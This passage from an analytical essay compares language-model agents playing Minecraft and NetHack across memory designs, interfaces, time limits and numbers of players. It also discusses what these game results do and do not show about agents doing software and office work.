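The median also comes from people playing for pleasure, with whatever difficulty and goals they chose. The record is a much stricter comparison, because specialists set it after a great deal of practice and abandon worlds that start badly. It shows how fast the game can be finished, and the agents took more than 230 times as long.

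A fairer test would be to have four people who had read guides to the game try to kill the dragon in the same world on Easy. The agents would still have the advantage of seeing through rock and the handicap of standing idle between programs.

### How much the interface matters

Agents that have to rely on the screen, as SIMA 2 does, face a harder task. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, researchers gave such agents a memory made of ordinary files, which holds five kinds of information:

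- **Episodic:** what the agent saw and did, and what happened next.
- **Spatial:** where these events took place.
- **Semantic:** facts, such as which cave contains iron.
- **Procedural:** methods the agent can reuse, as text or code.
- **Working:** the current plan and unanswered questions.

The agent receives the current screen image and a text summary of its position, health, inventory and nearby creatures. It replies with basic actions, such as holding down the attack button for 30 steps, or short routines, such as walking to a position. The researchers supplied no routines for harvesting trees or building a portal, but the agent can write its own scripts.

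Each attempt at the dragon task lasted 36,000 steps. A step is one game tick, or a twentieth of a second, so this is half an hour of play. GPT-6 Astra reached 16 of 24 milestones in all three test worlds. The best rival memory system averaged 12.7, and runs without lasting memory averaged 6.3. None of the 48 dragon runs, which covered three models and several versions of the memory, finished the task before the steps ran out.

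The memory study and the Gemini run differ in almost every condition that affects how far an agent gets.

| | Gemini run | Memory study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra, for the best result |
| Players | 4 | 1 |
| Information | Exact block and creature data, including behind rock | Screen image and a short text summary |
| Time in the game | 27 hours 14 minutes | 30 minutes |
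| While the model thinks | The game continues | The game waits |
| After a death | The world stays as it was | Inventory and changes to the world reset |
| Result | Dragon killed | 16 of 24 milestones |

The time limit alone could explain why the Gemini team finished and the agent in the memory study did not, since each Gemini player had about 54 times as long. By the game's clock, that agent was faster at first. In one run it collected netherrack, a block found in the Nether, within its half hour, while the Gemini team took an hour and 42 minutes to light a portal there. But half an hour of play could take up to 14 hours of real time, and the agent could keep notes from earlier lives.

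Claude Opus 5's results are clearer evidence that the setup matters. The model averaged 10.3 milestones in the memory study, but it killed the dragon in AI Bengineering's project using 37 high-level tools. The two projects differed in more than the interface, but they used the same model, so the model cannot explain the difference in results.

The memory study also shows why playing from the screen is hard. In a separate test, the researchers put an agent on a cleared platform with 64 blocks of obsidian and an exact description of a Nether portal. It had 6,000 steps, or five minutes, to build the frame, light it and step through. The agent with the file memory succeeded, but agents with the two rival memory systems did not finish the frame. A program using Mineflayer can instead place each block by its coordinates.

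Fighting blazes took even more work. One script in the study searches the image for the yellow of a blaze's rods and the orange of its flames. It ignores the corner of the screen that shows the player's own arm, which could otherwise look like a monster. A Gemini agent, by contrast, could get a blaze's exact position with one line of code.

Controlling the game in small steps also takes many more calls to the model. A dragon run with Claude Opus 5 and the file memory used 2,129 calls in half an hour of play and cost $108. The Gemini team made roughly 220 calls per player-hour, about one-nineteenth the rate, because each program could do more.

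### NetHack and the cost of dying

Joseph Suarez, a reinforcement learning researcher, considers NetHack far harder than Minecraft. NetHack is a dungeon game usually played in a text terminal. To win, or "ascend", the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god in a final set of levels.

*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) says NetHack is hard for people because death is permanent, information is scarce and the game tolerates few mistakes. A player who dies has to start again in a new dungeon, so any one of the Gemini team's 605 deaths would have ended a game of NetHack.

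Early language models made little progress in NetHack. *NetHack Learning Environment*, a results page for the BALROG set of game tests, reports that its best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress, where 100% means ascending (winning the game). The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached the third level of the dungeon.

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later won the game on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns. To Kenny's knowledge, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Kenny had expected a win to require a carefully handcrafted harness, but Astra wrote the whole harness itself.

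Astra won on its third attempt, so the range of plausible success rates is again very wide, from about 1% to 91%. The win still required a long stretch without a fatal mistake. If the risk of dying is the same on every turn, a player with a one-in-three chance of surviving 37,140 turns can die on average only once in

37,140 / ln 3 ≈ 34,000 turns

The Gemini players won despite dying about once every 11 minutes, so the NetHack result is stronger evidence than the Minecraft win of how well agents avoid fatal mistakes.

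Astra also won under favorable conditions. It played a Valkyrie, a character that NetHack players often recommend to beginners, and Kenny describes the run as "open book", with the game's source code available. Ryan and colleagues say that earlier wins by bots and AI agents were narrow and involved lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters.

Their company, Antithesis, which sells software-testing tools, built a system that finds a winning path on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds within five minutes. Unlike a player with one life, the system searches through many ways a game could unfold, so a death on one path does not end the search.

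Suarez's comparison is a fair warning against treating Minecraft as the hardest test available, but NetHack, though harder, doesn't test everything Minecraft does. NetHack waits for the player's next move, but a Minecraft monster can attack while the agent is still writing code. A standard NetHack game also has only one player, so winning doesn't require dividing up work or rescuing a teammate's equipment. A language model had already won NetHack by the time Faldor and colleagues published their paper, so the game's difficulty is no longer a reason to think such agents couldn't finish it.

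### From Minecraft to software and office work

Faldor and colleagues argue that difficult software projects and business tasks, like the run, require writing code over long periods and coordinating several agents. The run is good evidence for part of this claim, because the agents used their ordinary software tools, fixed their own errors, shared working code and kept pursuing one goal for more than a day.

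The run required less planning than its length suggests. Faldor and colleagues list only thirteen main steps, although they say that winning took a coherent plan across thousands of dependent steps. Many of the 2,783 programs repeated work after a death or an error. The number of programs measures how long the agents persisted, and persistence is useful in itself, but a better plan would have needed fewer programs.

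Free retries are the largest difference from most paid work. A player who dies in Minecraft loses some equipment, but an agent that deletes a customer's records or sends money to the wrong account may not be able to undo it. Suppose that one failure in a hundred did permanent damage. The chance of getting through 605 failures without any would be

0.99⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 0.2%

Even if only one failure in a thousand did permanent damage, the chance would be just 55%. Companies can reduce this risk by having agents work on copies, keep backups and ask for approval. Agents can already retry some software tasks easily, such as fixing code until it passes a set of tests, and the Minecraft result is more relevant to those.

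The goal was also unusually clear. The agents had to kill the dragon, the server log recorded its death, and nobody changed the objective halfway through. By contrast, an agent asked to improve a company's billing system may have to find out what its users want, settle conflicting requests and decide when the work is good enough.

Prior knowledge is another difference. Argon already knew Minecraft and Mineflayer well, but a model's training data is unlikely to include the undocumented rules of a private company's software. The run is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents would learn such rules on the job.

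Testing agents directly on work tasks is more informative than pointing out how those tasks resemble Minecraft. The memory study also tested its agent on 25 tasks in KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits. With GPT-6 Astra, the file memory that had helped in Minecraft raised the average score from 0.267 to 0.440 out of 1. But the agent still scored less than half the maximum, so its progress in the game would have been a poor guide to how well it did the work.

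### Comparisons that are still missing

The run combined four players, chat, shared notes, Easy difficulty and a familiar game. Researchers would have to change one of these factors at a time and repeat the run to find out how much each mattered. About 20 runs of each version would give them roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 90% to 50%.

A single agent, instead of four, should get two tests, one lasting 27 hours to match the team's clock time and one lasting 109 hours to match its player-hours. Extra time alone may not be enough for it to win. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reported on a 141-hour Minecraft test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier model in that test but did not finish. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed its bed and the chest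 holding its most valuable items, and Astra then spent several hours farming potatoes.

A teammate with spare equipment might have helped Astra recover, as bulicame helped the Gemini team by picking up the dropped eyes. But the two tests used different models and setups, so they cannot show whether the number of players explains the different results.

Running the agents without chat would show how much they needed urgent messages, and running them without shared notes would show how much a common record helped. Researchers should test these separately, because an agent without shared notes could still send coordinates by chat.

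The memory study suggests that notes about the world can help agents a great deal. When new agents had to find and mine a particular ore, they succeeded in 11 of 12 trials with an earlier agent's full memory and in only 1 of 12 with none. The benefit came mainly from memories that recorded where the ore was. The new agents inherited notes from an agent that had finished exploring, whereas the Gemini agents shared theirs while playing.

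Even on Easy, bulicame finished the fight with only 2.5 points of health. If monsters caused most of that damage, the same fight on Normal would probably have killed it. The Claude agent won on Normal, so language models can win at that setting, but that agent had tools the Gemini agents lacked.

Researchers could test agents in a version of Minecraft with unfamiliar rules by changing its recipes, renaming its items or making the dragon heal in a different way. An agent that relied on remembered facts would make mistakes, and the test would measure how quickly it noticed and corrected them. The organizers of the 2019 MineRL competition did a milder version of this when they retrained the finalists' agents with new textures and altered actions.

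Some language models can already learn unfamiliar rules in smaller games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the model has to work out the rules of each game. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% overall with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between calls and summarized long conversations. An altered Minecraft would test whether an agent can learn unfamiliar rules over a day of play. Researchers would need to use the same harness for every model to compare them fairly.
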